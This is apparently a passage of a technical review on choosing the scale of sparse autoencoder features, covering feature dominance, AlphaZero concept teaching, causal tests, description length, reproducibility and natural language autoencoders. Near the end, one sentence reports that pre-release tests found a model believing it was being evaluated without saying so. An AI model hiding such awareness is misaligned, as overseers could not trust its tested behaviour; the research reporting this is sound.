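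Chanin assumed the combinations in his benchmark rather than finding them in a language model. He also couldn't test automated interpretability scores with the benchmark, because its artificial features have no text for a language model to label.

### Features that carry most of the activation

Averaging an interpretability score over a dictionary gives every feature the same weight, although some are far more active than others. Zhang and Wang therefore measure a feature's dominance, its share of the total strength of all active features on an input x:

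dominance of feature i = zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

If three features fire with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The researchers average each feature's share over many inputs and divide the features into four equal groups, from most to least dominant.

Each label is tested with three passages on which the feature has low, medium and high activation. A language model reads the label and ranks the passages by predicted activation. The score is the share of trials in which the model gets the whole order right. Random guessing would score one in six.

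Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The dominant features scored lower in about 65% of SAEs. The gap was largest for BatchTopK and TopK SAEs, at 5.9 and 5.1 points, while Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap. The overall pattern remained when the researchers compared features that fire about equally often.

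Dominant features were also more redundant. For each feature, the researchers counted near-duplicates, meaning other features whose directions had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Yet their directions have a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to activations where neither feature was firing made the token "aim" more likely, and the two directions had nearly the same effect on the output.

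A dictionary could get a higher interpretability score for having separate "the" and "possessives" features, since both would be good labels, even though later layers seem to treat the two features much alike. Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. In the Bricken study, by contrast, "the" split into narrower features that made different words more likely.

These results don't establish that the network has important units without names. Dominance measures how much of the SAE's activation a feature accounts for, not how much the feature affects the output. Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the network's computation, but a strong feature could point in a direction that later layers don't use. A dominant feature that is hard to label could also be a mixture that the SAE created. The average gap in scores is only 2.3 points and depends on a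 language model's judgment. Most of the networks are small, though dominant features also scored lower in extra tests on larger ones with up to 32 billion parameters.

Counting labeled features can overstate how much of the network's activation a dictionary explains, because a few features may dominate it. If 90% of features have good labels but the other 10% carry 40% of the activation, the labeled features account for only 60% of it.

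### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

Better evidence for unnamed concepts comes from AlphaZero, which became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players don't have and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They didn't use an SAE. When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores many possible continuations, so the researchers compared the one it preferred with inferior ones. For each comparison, they looked for a direction v with as few large entries as possible that satisfies

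v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(inferior)

at every step, where z is the activation for the position on the board. Such a direction represents something that AlphaZero's preferred line has more of. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers kept a direction only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another AI system played better after studying positions that illustrated it. They then turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles.

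Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, first solved a set of puzzles on their own. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player had 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, and the percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the training and 24 out of 52 after. The fourth player improved by just one puzzle. There was no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the training, then missed it in a new puzzle on the same concept afterwards. The results suggest that strong players can learn some of these concepts, but they don't show how reliably.

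The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), acknowledges that the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. It describes one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". A scorer given only that phrase would probably struggle to predict which positions contain the concept. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as the judge does in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test.

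So the set of concepts that people understand can grow, and a dictionary that looks too fine or too strange today could become interpretable once people are taught its concepts. But the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers first removed concepts that another AI system couldn't learn. It also doesn't show that each direction is one of AlphaZero's own units, since several directions might separate the same good moves from bad ones.

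### Selective neurons that a network can spare

A feature can also be easy to name but unimportant. Researchers debated this about neurons years before SAEs became common. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit in an image network prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (average for preferred class − average for other classes) / (average for preferred class + average for other classes)

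A unit with an average activation of 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed.

Morcos and colleagues found that removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers. Removing selective units also did no extra damage in a much larger network trained on ImageNet photographs. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units could give a misleading picture of a network.

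Selectivity for a class isn't the same as interpretability. A curve detector is easy to understand but has low class selectivity if curves appear in every class. Morcos and colleagues say that they didn't measure selectivity for features such as curves and that their results might not apply to them.

Overall accuracy can also hide a unit's effect on particular classes. Suppose a network has ten equally common classes, and removing a unit lowers its accuracy on cats by 20 points but raises it on dogs and foxes by 9 points each. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that a unit's selectivity predicted its importance for particular classes reasonably well. However, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that the class that loses accuracy isn't always the one the unit is selective for.

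If two neurons are redundant, removing either one may change nothing. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a review of this debate, describes a study that removed many units together and found selectivity mildly beneficial. In another study, removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. But the review also describes work in which image networks needed little class selectivity and sometimes performed better with less of it. So how easily a neuron can be named is a poor guide to whether the network needs it, and the relationship varies with the kind of unit and the measure of harm.

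### From firing to effects

SAE features have the same problem. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied methods that select features by how closely their activation tracks a behavior. In one example, Gemma 2 completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature that one such method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers picked this example afterwards to illustrate the point, but they also proved a general result.

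A simplified case shows the idea. Suppose every activation in a sample of text has the form (a, 0). Two networks might turn an activation (a, b) into an output like this:

network 1: output = a

network 2: output = a + 5b

The two networks behave identically on the whole sample, so any statistic calculated from it is the same for both. But adding 1 to the second number changes the output by 0 in network 1 and by 5 in network 2. In general, then, we can't predict from observed activations what will happen if we push them in a direction in which they don't normally vary. An interpretability score based only on how a feature fires has the same limitation, however good the feature's label is.

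Researchers can calculate how sensitive a network's output is to a small change in a feature. Guo and colleagues compared predictions based on this sensitivity with predictions based on association, using four pairs of language models and SAEs. When removing a feature had an effect, the sensitivity-based predictions got the direction of the effect right in 91% to 97% of cases, and the association-based predictions in only 17% to 35%. The second range is below chance, perhaps partly because the association method uses only the last token and so predicts no effect for features that fire only earlier. The study tested methods for selecting features, not written labels, but it shows that a feature can accompany a behavior closely while having little influence on it.

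### The labeler's vocabulary

Human categories enter interpretability research most obviously through annotated lists of concepts, such as Klotz and colleagues' list of bird attributes, which had no general entry for orange birds. Schut and colleagues cite earlier work in which different annotated collections led to inconsistent conclusions about what a network represents.

Automated labeling doesn't use a fixed list of concepts, but the explainer model was trained on human writing and must answer in a short phrase. If a feature has no familiar name, the explainer will tend to label it with the closest idea that has one, as may have happened with the "Stark" feature in a random network. A scorer trained on similar text may have the same biases, so agreement between the two isn't fully independent evidence.

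The way studies select features makes human concepts seem to fit the network's units better than they do. *Explanations that Transfer* tested experts only on high-scoring features, and Liu and colleagues compared input and output meanings only where both labels were reliable. Both choices make sense for studying how people use labels, but the results describe only the features that were easiest to label.

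Discarding unlabeled features could greatly affect which dictionary size a researcher chooses. Suppose a small dictionary has 900 well-labeled features out of 1,000, and a larger one has 5,000 out of 10,000. If the researcher discards the unlabeled features, both dictionaries look fully interpretable, and the larger one appears to offer over five times as many concepts. But the comparison then omits half of the larger dictionary's features, some of which may be units that the network uses.

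### When agreement means something

Human concepts and a network's units are likely to overlap. People write about countries, animals and grammar because those categories are useful, and a network that predicts their writing will often need the same distinctions.

The overlap between human concepts and what a network learns doesn't seem to depend only on human data. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The rules of chess probably make some ideas useful to any strong player. But predicting a concept from activations doesn't prove that the network uses it.

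A good label is only weak evidence that a feature matches one of the network's own units if features that don't match usually get good labels too. Suppose, for illustration, that half the features in a dictionary match the network's units, and that 90% of these and 80% of the others have good labels. A good label then raises the probability that a feature matches a unit from 50% to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%. If 70% of the matching features and 10% of the others pass a causal test of their labels, passing raises the probability from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) ≈ 88%. Passing the causal test is much stronger evidence because few of the features that don't match pass it.

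Some labels have passed such tests. When Bricken and colleagues strengthened their Arabic-script feature, Arabic text became more likely. Schut and colleagues ran a similar test on human-labeled chess themes before looking for new concepts. They used sets of 100 puzzles whose solutions depend on a given theme, and AlphaZero solved more of them when its activations were shifted slightly toward that theme. Directions that detected their theme more accurately also produced larger improvements, which suggests that the labels described something AlphaZero uses.

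A causal test should also check that an intervention affects mainly what the label names. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a study of a toy network, removes a feature and divides the change in the intended output by the average change in all the others. If the intended output falls by 0.8 and the others change by 0.1 on average, the ratio is 8. A ratio near 1 would mean that removing the feature affects the intended output about as much as it affects the others on average.

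Even a feature's specific effect on the output may not determine the right scale. A broad feature for "the" and narrower ones for "the" in texts on different subjects could each affect the output in a way that fits its label. To choose between them, a researcher would also need to know whether the narrower features differ in their effects, which their labels can't show.

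## Other ways of choosing the scale

Researchers have proposed several label-free criteria for choosing the scale of features, such as how compactly a dictionary describes the activations or whether the same features appear in a second training run. Most of these criteria still depend partly on human judgment, though often less obviously.

### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else. For each activation, the sender transmits which features are active and how strongly, and the receiver uses the dictionary to rebuild it. The sender transmits the dictionary only once, so its cost hardly matters if there are many activations. The best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits while keeping the error within a chosen tolerance. With n features in the dictionary and B bits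 for each strength, a rough upper limit per activation is

description length ≈ L0 × (B + log₂ n)

The term log₂ n is the cost of specifying which feature is active. A larger dictionary raises that cost, but usually allows the same error with fewer active features, so the shortest description tends to lie between the extremes. For GPT-2 small, with B = 7, the formula gives:

| Code | Numbers sent | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
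|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation, no SAE | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| A published SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last code, apparently because they multiplied by 7 where their formula adds 7. The SAE has the shortest description either way. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the SAE, because it captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing.

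For a fairer test, they trained SAEs of various sizes and sparsities on images of handwritten digits, aiming for the same error each time. They rounded the strengths as coarsely as the error allowed and calculated the description length from how often each rounded value occurred. The features of wide, very sparse SAEs looked like whole digits from the collection, while those of narrow, dense SAEs looked like small fragments. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

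Strokes are a sensible way to break down digits, but Ayonrinde and colleagues judged this by eye, so human judgment was part of the evidence. They also trained these SAEs on the images rather than on a network's activations, so the result shows that the criterion can find a natural scale in data, but not that it can find the scale a network uses.

To keep features understandable to people, Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that explaining several features together be equivalent to explaining each one separately. A more complicated decoder might compress the activations further, but the meaning of one feature could then depend on which others were active. A dictionary of 25,000 features has over 312 million pairs, too many for anyone to study. Ordinary SAEs meet this requirement because they rebuild an activation by adding up directions.

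### When a combination deserves its own feature

Description length also gives a rule for when to add a feature for a combination. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. An SAE can have two entries, A and B, or three entries that never fire together: "A only", "B only" and "both". If p is the share of inputs on which an entry fires, the cost of sending whether it is active is

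H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| A and B occur together on | L0, two entries | L0, three entries | Bits, two entries | Bits, three entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (as expected by chance) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The three-entry dictionary is always sparser, so sparsity alone favors the combination. Description length favors it only if A and B occur together often enough.

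This rule can still choose the wrong dictionary. For example, if a network represents three colors and three shapes with six features, and all nine colored shapes are equally common, each feature is active a third of the time. The six features together require 6 × H(1/3) ≈ 5.5 bits, while nine features for the combinations require 9 × H(1/9) ≈ 4.5 bits. The rule would therefore choose "blue square" over "blue" and "square", even though the network has no unit for the combination. The difference arises because this code treats features as independent and so uses bits to allow for impossible cases, such as a shape that is both blue and red. A code that sent the color as one choice out of three, and the shape likewise, would need 3.2 bits with either dictionary, so the two would tie.

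The choice of dictionary also depends on how much error the researcher accepts, because the dictionary with the shortest description at one level of error may not have the shortest at another. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow researchers to set this tolerance by how much the network's predictions worsen when the rebuilt activation replaces the original, which at least ties the choice to the network's behavior.

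### The right number of active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso focus on L0. They showed in experiments with artificial data that a wrong L0 makes an SAE mix features. In a smaller version of the experiment, they built activations from five features, with an average of two active at a time, and made one feature tend to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. This small shortfall was enough to mix some of the fifth feature into the entries for each of the other four.

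Training moves away from the correct solution because an entry that mixes two features can have a lower error. Suppose feature 1 is present on a group of inputs and feature 2 on half of them, both at strength 1 and at right angles, but only one entry may fire. If the entry points exactly along feature 1, the squared error is 0 on the inputs with feature 1 alone and 1 on the inputs with both, an average of 0.5. If it leans 32 degrees toward feature 2, the errors are about 0.28 and 0.11, and the average falls by more than half, to 0.19.

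Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for the right L0 without knowing the true features by taking the dot product of each activation with every decoder direction. Most of these products should be close to zero if each direction represents one feature, because most features are absent from any given input, but many will be larger if the directions are mixtures of features. The researchers rank all the products from a batch of b activations and take the one in position n × b, where n is well above any plausible L0. In artificial data with a true L0 of 11, this value was lowest when L0 was set to 11.

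On Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, the value rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tests, SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best at using a few features to detect known categories. This L0 is above the 50 to 150 that *SAEBench* recommends. The agreement between the two measures is encouraging, but people chose the categories, so part of the evidence for the method depends on human concepts.

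The evidence for a single correct L0 is weaker in language models than in the artificial data. In one layer of Gemma 2, the curve had a long, shallow stretch instead of a clear minimum. Some directions seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed, so the best L0 may differ from feature to feature. The main tests also used only one dictionary size, about 33,000 features. A dictionary that is too small causes similar mixing, so a researcher can't choose L0 without also considering dictionary size.

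### Features that reappear in a second run

If an SAE finds the network's own units, retraining the SAE from a different random start should give the same features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should routinely report this consistency alongside reconstruction quality.

The usual method for finding features shared by two SAEs pairs each feature in one with a feature in the other to maximize the total cosine similarity. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a strict version, which counts a feature as shared only if it has the same partner when paired by encoder weights and by decoder directions, and both similarities are above 0.7.

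Some similarity arises by chance, and larger dictionaries have more of it. In 128 dimensions, the closest of 1,000 random directions to a given direction typically has a similarity of about 0.28, and the closest of 100,000 about 0.38. Researchers therefore need a random baseline for each dictionary size. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve equations from physics, uses a pair of random dictionaries of the same size.

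Judged against such baselines, an SAE's features can take much longer to become reproducible than its reconstruction error takes to stop improving. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small network that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data. Agreement between runs was no better than for random dictionaries by then, but it kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and leveled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a similar delay, and also that agreement on when features fire and what they do improved more slowly than agreement on their directions.

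The amount of data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each with one of the same type and size trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2, they found:

| SAE type | Activations | Encoder and decoder give the same partner | Both similarities also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
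| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

The SAE trained on 50 million activations reconstructed about as well as the one trained on 500 million, and interpretability scores showed no consistent trend with dataset size. Features paired across SAEs are also not necessarily the same. In one pair with moderate similarity, the feature from the smaller dataset fired on medical words and its partner fired on mathematical expressions and code. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well and have good labels even though training it on more data would change most of its features.

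Features that fail to reappear in another run may still reflect reproducible structure. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear. Stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction and prediction performance. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But groups of unstable features occupied the same low-dimensional regions in every run, although the SAEs divided those regions into features differently. SAEs built only from stable features reconstructed no worse in the paper's test.

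Apart from the choice of 0.7 as a threshold, reproducibility depends less on human concepts than any other criterion here. But it doesn't reliably identify a scale. Suppose a network represents a quantity as a circle, and two SAEs divide it evenly from different starting points. With four features each, the nearest partners can be as much as 45 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.71. With 24 features each, they are at most 7.5 degrees apart, a similarity of at least 0.99. The finer SAEs look almost perfectly reproducible, even though a circle has no natural number of parts.

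Two runs can also produce the same error. The training loss favors feature absorption, so a "starts with S" feature that doesn't fire on "short" could reappear in every run. Reappearing therefore doesn't establish that a feature is one of the network's own units, though a feature that fails to reappear is a poor candidate.

### Several scales in one dictionary

A nested, or Matryoshka, SAE avoids choosing a single size. Its features have a fixed order, and the first few hundred must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first few thousand, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The basic loss adds up the errors:

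loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the activation rebuilt from only the first m features. A 16,384-feature version in the study by Ghosh and colleagues uses m = 512, 1,536, 3,584, 7,680 and 16,384.

Nesting discourages absorption. Suppose the first group contains "starts with S" but not "short", and the directions p and s for the two are at right angles. On the word "short", the activation is p + s. If the specific feature absorbs a share δ of the general one, the general feature fires at strength 1 − δ, and the first group's error is

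‖p + s − (1 − δ)p‖² = 1 + δ²

In an ordinary SAE with a sparsity penalty, absorption doesn't increase reconstruction error and lowers the penalty by up to λδ, so complete absorption is best. Here absorption also adds δ² to the loss, which is therefore lowest at δ = λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the best amount of absorption falls from 100% to 5%. This protection against absorption disappears if both features belong to the same groups, so it depends on where the researcher puts the group boundaries.

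There is also a reason from description length to keep broad and narrow features together. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal, and half of those animals are birds. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare a dictionary that has separate entries for "bird" and "other animal" with one that has "animal" and sends "bird" only when "animal" is active:

separate entries: H(0.25) + H(0.25) ≈ 1.62 bits

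hierarchy: H(0.5) + 0.5 × H(0.5) = 1.5 bits

The hierarchy has the shorter description even though it has more active features, since a bird activates two of them.

However, Jin and colleagues note that nesting worsens reconstruction, presumably because features that have to work in small groups are less free to specialize. Tian and colleagues found the same drop in sensitivity with size in nested SAEs as in the other types they tested. The early features are also the ones that lower reconstruction error most, and these may be common features rather than especially broad ones.

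Jin and colleagues propose a rival method that penalizes spreading one feature over several entries with similar directions. For each entry, the penalty uses the square root of the sum of the entry's squared strengths over a batch of inputs. A feature that fires at strength 1 on four inputs incurs a penalty of √4 = 2 in one entry, but √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83 if two entries share the inputs equally. They count splitting "mathematics" into "algebra" and "geometry" as a failure, because they think it hides the concept the network uses. That might be right, but the penalty can't establish that, so their method builds in a judgment about the right scale.

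### Features of longer passages

Most SAEs describe one token at a time. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs to describe longer stretches of text. They divided documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained the SAEs on each chunk's average activation. The Mean-Chunk version reconstructs that average. The Cross-Chunk version uses it to predict the average of the neighboring chunk, which the network processes separately. The Joint-Chunk version does both, using the first half of a nested dictionary for the prediction. All three versions and the token-level SAEs used for comparison had 65,536 features, with 128 active.

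They then sampled 1,000 features from each SAE. They counted a feature as high-level if at least six of ten passages that strongly activated it shared a meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Of the sampled features, 34.8% were high-level for Mean-Chunk and 17.2% for a token-level BatchTopK SAE. The scale of features therefore depends on the span of text as well as on dictionary size and L0.

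The chunk-level features were also more useful in some tasks. In one test, the researchers removed giveaway words such as "wait" and then looked for text in which the writer abandons a plan and tries another. Mean-Chunk found 66% of the cases, while the token-level SAEs found under 5%. In another test, they searched for a passage from the same document as a given passage but with few words in common. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage among its top five results 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE.

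These tests favor features that persist over a passage, and the definition of "high-level" rests on a human distinction between meaning and wording. The network's own units may be smaller, because its later layers work with the activations of individual tokens rather than an average. Mean-Chunk was also the best at steering, which is some evidence that its directions affect the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes preliminary work on a similar idea, using SAEs that average over whole turns of a conversation.

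### Choosing by task

Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes for each task, which makes the choice of size depend on a measurable result. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a similar change in the team's whole approach, from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working directly on practical problems and measuring progress by experiment.

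The steering study by Wang, Hu and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how interpretable SAEs are and how useful they are for steering, which suggests that researchers can't use interpretability scores in place of testing SAEs on the task. The relationship became slightly weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.25, after they accounted for SAE type, sparsity and language model. The correlation was 0.42 among JumpReLU SAEs and −0.20 among Gated SAEs, though each group had only 18 SAEs.

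Many features steer badly, so Wang, Hu and colleagues also tried selecting the good ones. They strengthened one feature at a time and measured how much the network's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, then kept features with large changes. This needs no labels. The table gives average steering scores, where the maximum is 2:

| Language model | All sampled features | Best earlier selection method | Selection by change in confidence |
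|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

An SAE's gain from selection was unrelated to its interpretability score (correlation −0.07, 95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07). This doesn't justify Wang, Hu and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, for the features that steer best, because they measured the percentage gain and not the final score. An SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.40 gains only 100% but still steers better. The safer conclusion is that a label-free test of a feature's effect is a much better guide to steering than the interpretability of the whole SAE. Because the SAEs were all one size, the study can't show which size steers best.

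Choosing by task also has problems. Chanin found that two of the task-based measures in *SAEBench* are too unreliable to use. One tests whether removing features can break a misleading association that a classifier has learned, and the other tests whether removing the features for one category leaves other categories unaffected. Different SAEs can also do best on different tasks, and people decide which tasks count. A dictionary chosen for steering toward named concepts could work well for that purpose without matching the units the network computes with.

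### Translating activations into text

Another option is to do without a dictionary. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with AI safety within about 18 months, and to describing what models do at different levels of abstraction.

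Natural language autoencoders need no list of components. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both start as copies of the network under study. Training rewards them for accurate reconstruction, so the description has the same role as the list of active features in an SAE.

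Describing an activation in words requires no dictionary size, because the choice of words sets the scale. A description can mention a scientist, a physicist or Albert Einstein, and can combine broad and narrow terms in one sentence. More specific words help if they make the activation easier to reconstruct. Limiting the description's length would probably have an effect similar to limiting L0.

This makes human language more central than it is in an SAE. An SAE can learn a direction that nobody can name, as with the base64 feature before someone decoded it, but a text description has to put everything into words. Something like one of AlphaZero's unnamed chess concepts might get a long, awkward description or none at all. Training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative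 during training, and they checked important findings with other methods. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

### Three roles for interpretability

With other criteria available, interpretability can have a smaller role than deciding the scale alone. It can be the objective to maximize, a minimum requirement, or a tie-breaker between dictionaries that do equally well on other tests. Suppose a researcher has four dictionaries and has measured how many of their features pass a causal test:

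| Dictionary | Interpretability score | Features that pass the causal test |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 features | 0.88 | 40% |
| 16,000 features | 0.84 | 60% |
| 65,000 features | 0.78 | 70% |
| 262,000 features | 0.74 | 70% |

Maximizing interpretability selects the smallest dictionary, which does worst on the causal test. Requiring an interpretability score of at least 0.80 and then choosing by the causal test selects the dictionary with 16,000 features. Choosing by the causal test first and using interpretability to break the tie selects the dictionary with 65,000.

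Interpretability is easy to raise for the wrong reasons when it is used as an objective. Ghosh and colleagues compared training on randomly chosen activations with training on activations chosen to be as widely spread as possible. Training on the widely spread activations gave higher interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstruction. Simple token features would also raise the average score, as the results from random networks showed.

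A minimum requirement for interpretability makes sense when people have to read the features, for example to check a model for unwanted behavior. A dictionary that nobody understands is no use for that, however well it matches the network. But meeting the requirement isn't strong evidence of quality, since the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested had an average interpretability score of 0.87. If every feature had to meet the requirement, it would remove all the unnamed ones, including any that the network relies on. A requirement on the average score would keep them as long as enough other features had good labels.

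As a tie-breaker, interpretability matters only when the other tests can't separate the dictionaries. How often that happens depends on how large a difference counts as real. In the example, a researcher who ignores differences of less than 5 points on the causal test would choose the dictionary with 65,000 features. If the test were so noisy that a 10-point difference could be chance, the dictionary with 16,000 features would also be tied, and the researcher would choose it because it is the most interpretable.
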